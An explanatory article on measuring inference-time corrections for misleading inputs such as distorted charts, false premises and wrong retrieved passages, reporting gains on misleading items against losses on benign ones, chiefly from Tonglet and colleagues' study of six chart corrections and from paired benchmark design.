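# Testing whether inference-time corrections help on misleading inputs without harming benign ones

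## What an inference-time correction is and why it needs two scores

During training, an optimisation procedure sets a machine-learning model's weights, which are its internal numbers. At inference, the model answers inputs with those weights fixed. An inference-time correction is a change to a trained model's input, prompt, decoding or answering procedure that aims to reduce errors on misleading inputs. Such corrections are attractive because they need no retraining, and people who only rent access to a model can use most of them.

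The same change usually also acts on benign inputs, where there was nothing to correct, and it can turn right answers into wrong ones. A test with only misleading inputs would not reveal this, so a correction needs two scores, one for its effect on misleading inputs and one for its effect on benign ones.

### Misleading and benign inputs

A misleading input has a feature that pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, although the right answer can still be worked out or recognised. A benign input is the same kind of input without that feature.

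For example, a line chart might plot yearly road deaths, which rose from 200 to 300, on an inverted vertical axis. Larger numbers sit lower, so the line slopes down. A model that relies on the slope will answer that deaths fell, even though the tick labels show that they rose. The benign version plots the same numbers on an axis that runs upwards.

User claims can mislead a model in the same way. Suppose someone asks why Einstein received the Nobel Prize for the theory of relativity. The prize committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect, so a model that explains why the committee chose relativity has accepted a false premise. A benign version of the question asks why the committee honoured the photoelectric work.

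The third example comes from systems that search a collection of documents and put the passages they find into the prompt. Suppose one passage gives 1957 as the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened. The bridge opened in 1937, and other passages, or what the model learned in training, may well include the right year. If the passage gives the correct date instead, the input is benign.

Under this definition, a blurred scan is difficult rather than misleading, because it doesn't push the model towards any particular wrong answer. A false passage about a private firm's revenue that no other source mentions isn't misleading either, because nothing available could expose it. Whether an input is misleading also depends on the question. An inverted vertical axis does no harm when the user only wants to know in which year the chart begins. Benign inputs can also be difficult, and even a good model can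 misread an honest chart with forty overlapping lines.

### What a correction can change

The simplest correction is a warning in the prompt, such as telling the model that the axis may be inverted. On a benign chart this warning is misleading, and the model may reverse a correct reading or answer "cannot tell" about a chart it would otherwise have read correctly.

Other corrections add information to the input. For example, a program or the model itself extracts a chart's numbers into a table, and the model then receives both, or a search supplies more passages to compare with a suspect one. If the extraction misreads a bar, the model may rely on the incorrect table even though the chart is good.

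Some corrections go further and replace the input, giving the model the table instead of the chart, or a rewritten question instead of the user's. A sound replacement removes the misleading feature, but it also removes everything it failed to capture, and the model can no longer look back at the original. A rewriting step that removes doubtful premises will sometimes remove a true one, and the model will then answer a different question from the one the user asked. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) compared six corrections that warn the model, add to its input or replace it.

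Altered decoding changes how the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) and leaves the prompt as it is. A language model builds its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and decoding is the rule that turns those probabilities into a choice. One could run the model with and without the retrieved passage, compare the two sets of probabilities, and lower the probability of any token that is likely only because of the passage. That would suppress the false 1957. But retrieval is used largely to supply facts missing from the model's training, and the same correction would suppress a true date that came only from the passage, such as the date of an event after training ended.

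The last kind of correction is a second look at the answer. Either the model receives its own first answer with an instruction to check it, or a second model reviews it. The correction can itself become a misleading feature, because an instruction to look for a mistake suggests that there is one. A model that follows this suggestion will abandon right answers as well as wrong ones.

In each of these cases, the correction does harm because it leads the model to discount a cue that is usually reliable on benign inputs. A falling line normally does mean a falling quantity, and a retrieved passage is normally true. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes a similar problem in training, where high accuracy often depends on shortcut correlations that hold only in a particular environment, and methods that discourage these shortcuts often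 lower accuracy in that environment.

One way to limit the damage is to add a gate, a detector that applies the correction only to inputs it classifies as misleading. Real gates misclassify some benign inputs, and the correction still harms those inputs.

### Four accuracies

The test measures accuracy on misleading and benign inputs, each with and without the correction, which gives four accuracies. The baseline is the same model on the same items without the correction. The table gives invented figures for a test with 100 misleading and 100 benign items.

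| | Baseline | With the correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading items | 30% | 50% | Δm = +20 points |
| Benign items | 90% | 84% | Δb = −6 points |

Δm and Δb are the changes in accuracy on misleading and benign items. On these figures, the correction appears worthwhile. The gain on misleading items is more than three times the loss on benign ones, and average accuracy over all 200 items rises from 60% to 67%.

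If one input in twenty is misleading when the system is in use, 1,000 questions will include 50 misleading and 950 benign ones. The baseline answers 15 of the misleading questions and 855 of the benign ones correctly, for a total of 870. With the correction, the system answers 25 and 798 correctly, for a total of 823. The correction therefore gains 10 correct answers on misleading questions and loses 57 on benign ones. This makes the system worse overall unless an error on a misleading input is more than 5.7 times as harmful as an error on a benign one. The test obscured this because half of its items were misleading.

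A report should give all four numbers. Without the two benign figures, readers can't see whether the correction harms benign items. If the report gives only the accuracies with the correction, 50% and 84%, readers can't tell whether the benign accuracy of 84% is a loss of six points, no change, or a gain. The benign change also helps explain a gain on misleading items. If a correction raises accuracy on both kinds of item by ten points, it has probably made the model better at reading charts in general, and its makers should hesitate to claim that it protects against deception in particular.

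### Two senses of "paired"

Tests of this kind often involve pairs, and the word covers two quite different arrangements.

Matched twins are a misleading and a benign version of one item that differ only in the misleading feature, such as the road-death chart with its axis inverted and the same chart with its axis upright. Once someone has built the twins, comparing the baseline's answers on them measures how much the feature harms the model's performance.

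Paired outcomes are the results on one item with and without the correction, so comparing them measures what the correction does. They require no special construction, because the evaluator only has to run the same item twice and keep both results. McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong results, should be applied to paired outcomes when the question is whether a correction helps. If an evaluator applies it to matched twins, the result will concern the effect of the inverted axis rather than the correction.

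A study can include both twins and run the model on each with and without the correction, which gives four answers per underlying item. Suppose the baseline reads the upright chart correctly and the inverted one wrongly, while the corrected system does the reverse. The correction has then fixed one answer and broken another on the same data and question. A set without twins can also show fixes and breaks, but the broken items might simply be different charts with different difficulties.

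### The history of clean and robust accuracy

The practice of reporting two scores comes from image classification. In the 2010s, researchers there studied adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered to make the classifier get them wrong, often in ways too small for a person to notice. The main defence was adversarial training, which trains the model on such images. It changes the weights, so it is not an inference-time correction, but it raised the same problem, that a gain on altered images could come with a loss on unaltered ones. Accuracy on unaltered images was called clean, natural or standard accuracy, and accuracy under attack was called robust accuracy. These correspond to benign and misleading accuracy here.

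Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which the two goals provably conflict. Each item has a label, +1 or −1. One strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. There are also a large number d of faint features, each of which is random noise with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. Averaging the faint features cancels most of the noise, so a classifier that relies on the average is right more than 99% of the time once η reaches 3/√d. An attacker who may shift every feature by 2η can reverse the sign of each faint feature's mean, so that the average points to the wrong label. The same shift barely changes the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1.

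Their theorem applies to every possible classifier for this task. If the strong feature agrees with the label with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean items can reach at most 19% under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. The bound holds because an attacked item whose strong feature is right looks exactly like a clean item of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. To get nearly all clean items right, a classifier has to follow the faint features when they conflict with the strong one, but under attack the faint features indicate the wrong class. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, but it gives up more than four points of clean accuracy.

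Results on real images were broadly similar. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, most visibly on handwritten digits, but reduced it when there were many. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, also from 2018, reported a trade-off between accuracy and robustness across 18 image models.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted alteration can push across its decision boundary. The paper's toy example cuts a line into short strips with alternating labels, each as wide as the largest alteration the attacker may make. The best ordinary classifier makes no errors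 on clean points but fails on every point under attack. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time in both conditions, so it has the better robust score, but only because it ignores its input. Similarly, inverted axes would not affect a chart reader that answered "cannot tell" to everything. The paper's training method, TRADES, penalises both kinds of error and lets the developer set the balance between them with a tuning parameter.

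By 2019, reporting both scores had become standard advice. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) listed failure to report clean accuracy among the flaws that can invalidate a claim of robustness. They wrote that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack would do little harm. For defences that refuse to answer suspicious inputs, they said evaluators should check how many clean inputs are refused and plot how clean accuracy falls as the refusal threshold gets stricter.

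Researchers disputed whether the trade-off was unavoidable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied to Tsipras and colleagues that real image collections differ from the artificial task. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack changes no pixel by more than 0.031. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes lie far enough apart, a fully accurate and fully robust classifier exists, though the proof does not show how to find it in practice. They attributed the observed losses to training methods. Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed that even where a perfect classifier exists, a model may in practice owe part of its accuracy to brittle features, and will lose that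 part when robust training removes them.

The theory is still developing. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that robust training moves the ideal decision boundary by at most order √ε, where ε is the size of the permitted alteration, or order ε if the ideal boundary is smooth. The proof assumes sufficiently flexible classifiers and some regularity in the data. Small alterations therefore move the boundary only a little, but the result doesn't directly bound how many answers change. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found less encouraging results in practice when it compared 184 adversarially trained image models with undefended models of the same or a related architecture. The mean loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four test settings, and only two defended models beat their counterparts,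 each by less than half a point.

Bunzel also found that papers on robust models almost always reported the defended model's clean and robust accuracy but rarely the clean accuracy of an undefended one, so readers could not see how much the defense reduced clean accuracy. The undefended accuracy was hard to reconstruct afterwards, because for 94 of the 184 models no published figure existed for the exact architecture and one for a related architecture had to be used. The comparison is much easier for inference-time corrections. They leave the weights unchanged, so the undefended counterpart is the same model with the correction switched off, and measuring its clean accuracy takes one more run over the benign items.

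## A worked case: six corrections for misleading charts

Tonglet and colleagues first posted their study of misleading charts in February 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published the final version in July 2026. They measured how often misleading charts deceive multimodal large language models, which accept images as well as text, and then scored six corrections on both misleading and benign charts. They say other work on misleading charts had not examined the trade-off between performance on the two kinds of chart.

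### The charts and the questions

Each item is a chart with a question about the data behind it. Most of the items come from CALVI, CHARTOM and VLAT, three tests other researchers designed to measure how well people read charts. The rest are misleading charts from the real world.

| Source | Data | Misleading items | Benign items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | invented | 45 | 15 |
| CHARTOM | invented | 56 | 56 |
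| VLAT | real | 0 | 53 |
| Real-world charts | real | 42 | 0 |
| Total | | 143 | 124 |

Only CHARTOM supplies matched pairs of misleading and benign charts, one pair for each of its 56 questions. VLAT has 53 questions on 12 charts, with three to seven per chart. The real-world charts came from a published collection without questions, so Tonglet and colleagues wrote a multiple-choice question for each one.

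The misleading items contain 17 kinds of distortion in very unequal numbers. Inverted axes appear in 26 items and truncated axes (ones that don't start at zero, or that skip a stretch in the middle) in 21, but three of the other kinds appear in only one item each.

Of the 143 misleading items, 115 are multiple-choice, 20 require a number and 8 require putting things in order. A number counts as right if it is within 5% of the true value, and the other answers have to match exactly. Random guessing would score 25.6% on the misleading set.

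### Accuracy without any correction

The 19 models in the main experiment all date from 2023 and 2024. They averaged 26.4% accuracy on misleading charts, about what guessing would achieve. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 39.9%. Every model did worse on the misleading set than on the benign one, by 23.8 points on average. The two sets contain mostly different charts, so some of that gap could come from differences in difficulty, but the CHARTOM twins show a similar pattern. Of the 19 models, 14 scored more than 20 points lower on the misleading twins than on the benign ones.

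The smallest InternVL model got 19.1% of the misleading multiple-choice questions right, below the 31.3% expected from guessing. The distortions probably led it to wrong answers, so an average near chance doesn't mean that the models were guessing. The charts also deceive people. In earlier studies, human readers' accuracy was 80% on CALVI's benign charts and 39% on its misleading ones, compared with 89% and 49% for CHARTOM.

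The models averaged 34.7% on the real-world charts, compared with 24% on the misleading charts from CALVI and 22% on those from CHARTOM. Prior knowledge may explain part of the difference. Tonglet and colleagues identified 22 real-world questions that someone could answer from general knowledge, and GPT-4o answered 77% of them correctly with the chart and 50% without it. A model can't rely on prior knowledge when the data are recent.

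A smaller experiment tested consistency, using four pairs of charts in which both charts show the same data. The models rated what each chart showed, such as the increase in home sales, on a scale from 1 to 6. The ratings differed significantly for the two pairs with a truncated axis, but not for a pair of bubble charts or a pair of pie charts with 3D effects. Tonglet and colleagues call these results preliminary.

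### The six corrections, step by step

The researchers tried the corrections on three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: Qwen2VL-7B, Ovis1.6-9B and InternVL2.5-8B. All three have 7 to 9 billion parameters and had scored below chance on the misleading charts.

One CALVI item uses a line chart of GDP per capita in "country Z". The ticks on the vertical axis are unevenly spaced, which distorts the slope of the line. The question is whether GDP per capita grew faster from 2000 to 2003 than from 2005 to 2008. It did, but without a correction the model answers "false".

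1. For the warning, the researchers add a sentence to the prompt which states that the chart has a design flaw and defines that flaw. Here the definition is that the tick values on one axis are not equally spaced.
2. For the axes correction, the model first lists the axis labels and tick values in response to a separate prompt. The researchers then put this list into the question prompt, next to the chart.
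3. For the table correction, the model writes out the chart's data as a table, and the table goes into the prompt next to the chart.
4. The fourth correction adds both the table and the axes.
5. For table-based answering, the model extracts the same table, but a second model, the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, answers the question. It receives the table and never sees the chart.
6. For redrawing, Qwen2.5-7B turns the extracted table into code for Matplotlib, a plotting library for the Python programming language. Running the code produces a new chart with default settings, and the original model answers from that chart. If the code fails, the model gets the original chart instead.

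In this example, only redrawing the chart led to the right answer. The extracted table showed GDP per capita rising from 10,000 to 25,000 in the first period and from 31,000 to 38,000 in the second, which was enough to answer the question, but Qwen2.5-7B still answered "false" from it.

### Gains and losses

The table gives accuracy in per cent for each of the three models, on misleading charts (M) and benign charts (B).

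| Correction | Qwen2VL-7B, M | Qwen2VL-7B, B | Ovis1.6-9B, M | Ovis1.6-9B, B | InternVL2.5-8B, M | InternVL2.5-8B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 22.4 | 48.4 | 24.5 | 56.5 | 23.8 | 57.3 |
| Warning | 23.1 | 50.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 57.3 |
| Axes added | 21.7 | 48.4 | 28.0 | 51.6 | 23.8 | 56.5 |
| Table added | 28.0 | 50.0 | 21.0 | 46.8 | 25.9 | 50.8 |
| Table and axes added | 28.0 | 47.6 | 23.8 | 49.2 | 25.2 | 54.8 |
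| Table-based answering | 42.0 | 41.1 | 39.9 | 47.6 | 44.1 | 52.4 |
| Redrawing | 32.2 | 46.0 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 25.9 | 52.4 |

Table-based answering produced by far the largest gains on misleading charts. Qwen2VL-7B's accuracy on them rose from 22.4% to 42.0%, or 28 more right answers out of 143. Its accuracy on benign charts fell from 48.4% to 41.1%, or 9 fewer right answers out of 124. Ovis1.6-9B gained 15.4 points on misleading charts and lost 8.9 on benign ones, while InternVL2.5-8B gained 20.3 and lost 4.9. Whether the method is worth using depends on how common misleading charts are in practice.

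These changes are relative to the baseline row above. The study's first experiment gives slightly different baselines for the same models, such as 50.8% rather than 48.4% for Qwen2VL-7B on benign charts. The largest loss on benign charts from table-based answering is 8.5 points in the study's text but 8.9 in its detailed results.

For two of the models, redrawing did less harm on benign charts than table-based answering. Qwen2VL-7B gained 9.8 points on misleading charts and lost 2.4 on benign ones, and Ovis1.6-9B gained 14.7 and lost 3.3. Ovis1.6-9B gained nearly as much as it did with table-based answering and lost well under half as much. InternVL2.5-8B gained only 2.1 points and lost 4.9, the same loss as with table-based answering.

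Tonglet and colleagues checked the changes with McNemar's test. Table-based answering produced significant gains for all three models and significant benign losses for two. Redrawing produced significant gains for two models and no significant benign losses, so the researchers call it the more attractive option when benign accuracy is a priority. That advice is reasonable for Qwen2VL-7B and Ovis1.6-9B, but all three models lost some benign accuracy, and a non-significant result on 124 items doesn't rule out a real loss. Answers to these items are also somewhat unstable. When the researchers shuffled the multiple-choice options three times in the February 2025 version, Qwen2VL-7B's benign accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which is larger than a loss of two or three points.

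### Why adding information did so little

Adding the extracted table to the prompt alongside the misleading chart helped very little, even though the table often contains the right numbers. Qwen2VL-7B gained 5.6 points on misleading charts and InternVL2.5-8B gained 2.1, while Ovis1.6-9B lost 3.5. Tonglet and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the image, meaning that the models tend to follow the chart when it disagrees with the table.

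With the added table, Ovis1.6-9B also lost 9.7 points on benign charts, the largest such loss from any of the six corrections, and it did not improve on misleading ones.

The axes correction failed in a similar way. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, the three models listed the axes correctly for 20 to 25 of them. But for at least half of the sample, a model had the axes right and still gave a wrong answer. The list of ticks shows that an axis runs downwards, but the model then has to reread the line with that in mind, and these models mostly didn't. For distortions such as 3D effects, the axes contain no clue. When the ticks were uneven, the models tended to list evenly spaced ticks that were not on the chart.

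Table-based answering and redrawing both remove the original chart, and Tonglet and colleagues conclude that this is why they work. Redrawing is better evidence for that conclusion, because table-based answering also changes which model answers the question. Redrawing keeps the original model, and it still helped Qwen2VL-7B and Ovis1.6-9B considerably. For InternVL2.5-8B, redrawing added 2.1 points and table-based answering added 20.3, so much of the larger gain may come from the second model or from the switch to text.

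The warning achieved little even under the best possible conditions. The researchers took the name of each distortion from the dataset's labels, so every warning was true and specific. In real use, a detector would have to identify the distortion and would sometimes get it wrong, so the gains of 0.7, 4.9 and 0.7 points are an upper bound on what this warning can achieve for these three models. The researchers couldn't write a standard warning for five kinds of distortion, covering 18 items, because those charts mislead only when paired with a particular question.

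The benign scores under the warning are harder to interpret, because a benign chart has no distortion to name and the study doesn't explain what warning, if any, these charts received. Accuracy on them barely changed, but that doesn't show how much harm false warnings from a real detector would do. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2026) addresses automatic detection separately.

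### How extraction errors cause the benign loss

Tonglet and colleagues attribute the benign loss from table-based answering to wrong or missing values in the extracted tables.

Their tests with other extractors support this. They repeated table-based answering with DePlot and MatCha, two smaller models that specialise in turning charts into tables. Qwen2.5-7B remained the answering model, so the differences in accuracy must come from the tables. On benign charts, accuracy was 52.4% with tables from InternVL2.5-8B, 46.0% with DePlot's and 37.9% with MatCha's. The benign set includes bubble charts and treemaps, which were not in either specialised model's fine-tuning data.

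Extracting data from misleading charts is even harder. A perfect extractor would produce the same table from both charts in a CHARTOM pair. For each of the three models, the two tables matched exactly in only 4 of the 56 pairs, and partly in another 13 or 14.

The researchers also checked by hand every table that InternVL2.5-8B extracted for the ten most common distortions.

| Distortion | What is wrong with the chart | Items | Correct tables |
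|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Bars or slices don't match their printed values | 7 | 85.7% |
| Truncated axis | The axis doesn't start at zero or has a gap | 21 | 81.0% |
| Cherry-picking | The chart shows only a selected part of the data | 6 | 66.7% |
| Inconsistent tick intervals | Ticks are unevenly spaced | 12 | 50.0% |
| Inappropriate axis range | The range is too wide or too narrow | 15 | 46.7% |
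| Inappropriate aggregation | The chart groups the data in a way that invites a false conclusion | 8 | 37.5% |
| Inappropriate item order | Labels or legend entries are out of order | 9 | 33.3% |
| Inverted axis | Values run in the unusual direction | 26 | 15.4% |
| 3D effects | Nearer parts look larger | 12 | 8.3% |
| Dual axis | Two series use two different scales | 8 | 0.0% |

A truncated axis is easy to handle because the model only has to line up the top of each bar with the tick labels. With misrepresentation, the right number is often printed on the bar, and the model copies it. In both cases the resulting table is usually correct, and it leaves out the misleading shape.

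Inverted axes fit the study's explanation less well. Tonglet and colleagues list them among the distortions that a table eliminates. A table has no vertical axis, but the model has to read the chart to fill in the table, and InternVL2.5-8B produced a correct table for only 4 of the 26 inverted axes. If the model reads a falling line as falling numbers, the table will contain the false trend, and the answering model will have no tick labels that could expose the mistake. Some of the incorrect tables may still preserve the overall trend, which is enough to answer certain questions.

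Dual axes cause similar trouble. In one example, InternVL2.5-8B read both lines against the left-hand axis and then switched to the right-hand axis for 2022.

Other distortions mislead even when the table is correct. If the chart shows its categories in a confusing order, the table will normally have the same order. If the chart leaves out inconvenient years, the table leaves them out too.

A wrong table can also lead to a right answer. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, answering from Qwen2VL-7B's tables gave 12 right answers, 5 of them from incorrect tables. Tonglet and colleagues explain that this typically happens when the right answer is "not enough information" and the answering model chooses it because values are missing from the table. These answers add to the measured gain even though they don't reflect a better reading of the chart. On a benign chart whose question has an answer,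 the same missing values would produce an error.

Redrawing uses the same tables, so their mistakes carry over to the new charts. In another sample of 30 misleading charts, depending on the model, 7 to 12 of the new charts had the right form but wrong values, and 11 to 13 were correct in both respects. Redrawing probably does less harm to benign charts partly because it often leaves them unchanged. The method doesn't handle maps, and when the code fails, the model gets the original chart. The code ran for about 80% of scatter plots and stacked bar charts and for more than 90% of the other types. This works a little like a gate, but it depends on how hard the chart is to redraw, not on whether it is misleading.

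### Chain-of-thought prompting

In the results so far, the models gave only a final answer. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning first. Used alone, this raised accuracy on both misleading and benign charts. Most of the gains were modest, but InternVL2.5-8B improved by more than 10 points on misleading charts. However, the reasoning often started from a misreading. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, the distortion still caused 14 to 18 wrong answers, depending on the model, while faulty arithmetic caused only 3 or 4.

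The combination with table-based answering was more useful. It made no significant difference on misleading charts, but it nearly eliminated Qwen2VL-7B's loss on benign charts and turned InternVL2.5-8B's loss into a gain. This suggests that extraction errors caused only part of the loss on benign charts. Careful reasoning can't restore a value missing from the table, so some of the lost answers were probably recoverable from the tables. Some of the improvement may also come from the general benefit of chain-of-thought prompting, because the researchers compared the combination with a baseline that answered directly.

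Redrawing had a different effect. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy on benign charts. On misleading charts, it greatly improved accuracy for InternVL2.5-8B and slightly reduced it for Ovis1.6-9B. Tonglet and colleagues advise caution in using chain-of-thought prompting.

### The reversal on GPT5-mini

Newer models read misleading charts better, but still did worse on them than on benign ones. Three commercial models from 2025 scored between 42.0% and 55.9% on the misleading set, and each scored at least 24 points higher on the benign set. The researchers tried the two successful corrections on one of these models, GPT5-mini, and on ChartGemma, a small chart-specialist model that had done very badly in the first experiment.

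Table-based answering lowered GPT5-mini's accuracy by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 points on benign ones, but raised ChartGemma's by 27.3 and 23.4 points, respectively. The next table includes these results and those of the other three models. For ChartGemma and GPT5-mini, the figures after correction are the baseline plus the reported change.

| Model that extracted the table | Misleading, before and after | Benign, before and after |
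|---|---|---|
| ChartGemma | 18.9% → 46.2% | 23.4% → 46.8% |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 22.4% → 42.0% | 48.4% → 41.1% |
| Ovis1.6-9B | 24.5% → 39.9% | 56.5% → 47.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 23.8% → 44.1% | 57.3% → 52.4% |
| GPT5-mini | 53.2% → 44.1% | 81.5% → 61.4% |

Before the correction, the five models' accuracy on misleading charts ranged from 18.9% to 53.2%. Afterwards, it ranged from 39.9% to 46.2%. The range probably narrowed because Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions in every case, so the final score depended more on it than on the model that read the chart. Models that start well below this range gain accuracy, while those that start above it lose accuracy. ChartGemma improved by similar amounts on misleading and non-misleading charts, so its gain seems to come more from a better answering model than from protection against deception.

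Tonglet and colleagues likewise blame GPT5-mini's losses on the weaker reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B. They did not report a run in which GPT5-mini answered from its own extracted table, so their result doesn't establish that tables are bad for strong models. GPT5-mini did answer the questions itself with redrawing, and it gained 2.8 points on misleading charts and lost 3.2 on benign ones.

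## Building the misleading and benign test items

Most of the misleading charts that Tonglet and colleagues used had no benign counterpart, but an evaluator who builds the test items can make one for each. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*. Their benchmark, VisDeception, contains 800 pairs of charts, 100 for each of eight kinds of distortion. They used it to measure how far each distortion moves a model's answers and to test a correction, but the same construction would suit a test of almost any correction.

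### Making a pair

The evaluator first chooses a feature that pushes readers towards a predictable wrong answer, because the question must give them the chance to make that mistake. For each kind of chart distortion, Mahbub and colleagues wrote down the false impression it creates, then wrote a question about it. A truncated axis makes the gap between two bars look larger than it is, so they asked how large the difference is. The other seven kinds are inverted axes, dual axes, stretched or squashed charts, 3D pies and donuts, bubbles out of proportion to their values, chart types that don't suit the data, and confusing colour scales on maps.

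Research on human readers can suggest distortions to test, but it can be a poor guide to which ones deceive models. Tonglet and colleagues found that models averaged 7.4% on charts that misuse area to show values, while people in an earlier study averaged 91.5%. People did worse than models on charts with dual axes, scoring 16.1% against 35.5%.

To make the two charts, Mahbub and colleagues took data tables from ChartQA, a public set of chart questions whose data come from real sources, and wrote programs to draw them. A program can change one setting without changing anything else. Their main plotting libraries couldn't produce a few distortions, such as a gap in the middle of an axis, so they edited those images by hand and restricted the edits to the distortion itself. If hand editing leaves a smudge or a slightly different font, those traces will appear only on misleading charts, and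 a gate could learn to detect them instead of the distortion. Putting the benign twin through the same editing step would prevent this.

The correct answer should come from the data table, because a person who reads it off the chart may also be misled by the distortion. Every VisDeception question has seven ordered options, and a script picks the correct one. In one item, the revenues of Manchester United and Liverpool differ by about 15%, so the third option is correct.

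The evaluator then has to check that this answer holds for both charts. One VisDeception question asks about the trend of a line, and its options define a slight increase as less than 25% of the vertical axis's range and a moderate increase as 25% to 75%. Inverting the axis doesn't change its range, so the answer is the same for both twins. Truncating the axis does change its range, which can change the answer. Suppose sales rise from 40 to 60. On an axis from 0 to 100, the rise covers 20% of the range and counts as slight, but on an axis from 35 to 65, it covers 67% and counts as moderate. A model that answered "moderate" for the second chart would be correct, but an evaluator using the first chart's answer key would mark it as deceived. Options defined by the data, such as a percentage change in sales, don't have this problem.

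The misleading chart must also contain enough information to work out the answer. A 3D pie chart without printed percentages, for example, may not let readers recover the shares reliably. Someone who knows about the distortion should try to answer each misleading item from the chart alone, and the evaluator should drop any items that person can't answer.

The data need to vary too, so that the distortion doesn't always suggest the same wrong answer. Suppose every inverted-axis pair plots rising data, so all the misleading lines fall and all the benign ones rise. If the baseline model simply follows the line, a crude correction that makes it answer "rose" whenever it sees a falling line would get every item right, even though it would misread a benign chart of falling data.

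| Data | Axis | Line | Baseline | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Inverted | Falls | "Fell" (wrong) | "Rose" (right) |
| Rising | Upright | Rises | "Rose" (right) | "Rose" (right) |
| Falling | Inverted | Rises | "Rose" (wrong) | "Rose" (wrong) |
| Falling | Upright | Falls | "Fell" (right) | "Rose" (wrong) |

When the test data contains only rising series, the correction raises accuracy on misleading charts from 0% to 100% and leaves accuracy on benign charts at 100%. Adding an equal number of falling series lowers both scores to 50%. The benign score drops because the correction gives the wrong answer for every benign chart of a falling series.

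Before running anything, the evaluator should set some pairs aside for tuning, because anyone who adjusts a warning's wording while watching the test score will fit the warning to those particular items. Both twins and any other question about the same data should go on the same side of the split. With a set the size of VisDeception, the evaluator could set aside 25 pairs of each kind and still have 600 for the final test.

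### What generated charts leave out

Mahbub and colleagues acknowledge that charts drawn by a program lack much of what surrounds real misleading charts, such as captions, annotations and a story the chart is meant to support. Real charts also often combine several distortions, while a VisDeception chart has one. The benchmark covers only distortions that leave the data unchanged and suit a multiple-choice question with a computable answer, so it excludes cherry-picked data.

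It's hard to say which way this biases the results. A headline that repeats the false impression could make a real chart more deceptive than its generated counterpart, while printed values could expose the distortion. For corrections that extract a table, clean computer-drawn charts are probably too easy, since a program can read them more easily than a decorated newspaper graphic or a photographed slide. The test would then overstate the gain on misleading charts and understate the loss on benign ones. So a set of real misleading charts is still worth having, even if most of them have no twin.

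### Contrast sets and paired controls

Language researchers used paired test items before anyone applied them to misleading charts. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) addresses accidental patterns in test data. In one well-known collection, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the sentence does follow. A model can learn such patterns and score well on test items from the same source without understanding much.

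Gardner and colleagues proposed that experts make small edits to existing test items that usually change the right answer. For example, if a caption correctly describes two chow dogs in a picture, replacing "two" with "three" makes it false. The original and its variants form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, and the best models of the time scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original items. For many of the datasets, one person could produce around 1,000 items in about a week.

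A contrast set makes a small change to the input that changes the right answer, whereas a VisDeception pair changes the chart visibly but keeps the right answer the same. A test of corrections benefits from both. A model that answers "rose" to everything is consistent across any VisDeception pair, and its error shows only on charts with falling data. In the table above, the upright charts of rising and falling data form a contrast set, and so do the two inverted ones.

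Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HallusionBench*, applied paired controls to questions about images. They collected 165 images and made 181 edited versions by hand, for instance by flipping a picture, masking part of it or changing the characters in a chart. They ask the same yes-or-no question about the original and the edited image. The right answer often changes, and when it does, a model that ignores the image can't get both right. GPT-4V, the strongest of the 15 models they tested, answered every version correctly for 31.42% of questions, and none of the others reached 16%. These figures are lower than ordinary accuracies partly because every version must be answered correctly, and random guessing gets two yes-or-no questions both right only a quarter of the time. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) still uses HallusionBench as one of its tests of hallucination.

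Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure reveals a weakness, but a pass doesn't prove that the model has none, because the experts who write the sets can't try every variation. Benign twins have the same limit. They can show that a correction is harmful, but a correction that causes no failures on them may still harm other kinds of benign inputs.

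### Twins or a separate benign set

Many evaluators collect their benign items separately from their misleading ones. In *MisVisFix*, Das and Mueller (2025) used 360 misleading charts and 90 valid ones to test a tool that finds and repairs flaws in charts. The misleading charts came from an existing research collection that sorts flaws into 74 types, and the valid ones came from academic journals, government reports and major news outlets. Three experts checked the valid charts, and the full set has a planned mix of chart types, but the two groups still come from different sources. If the valid charts tend to have tidier titles or plainer colours, a detector could score well by recognising those features rather than the flaws.

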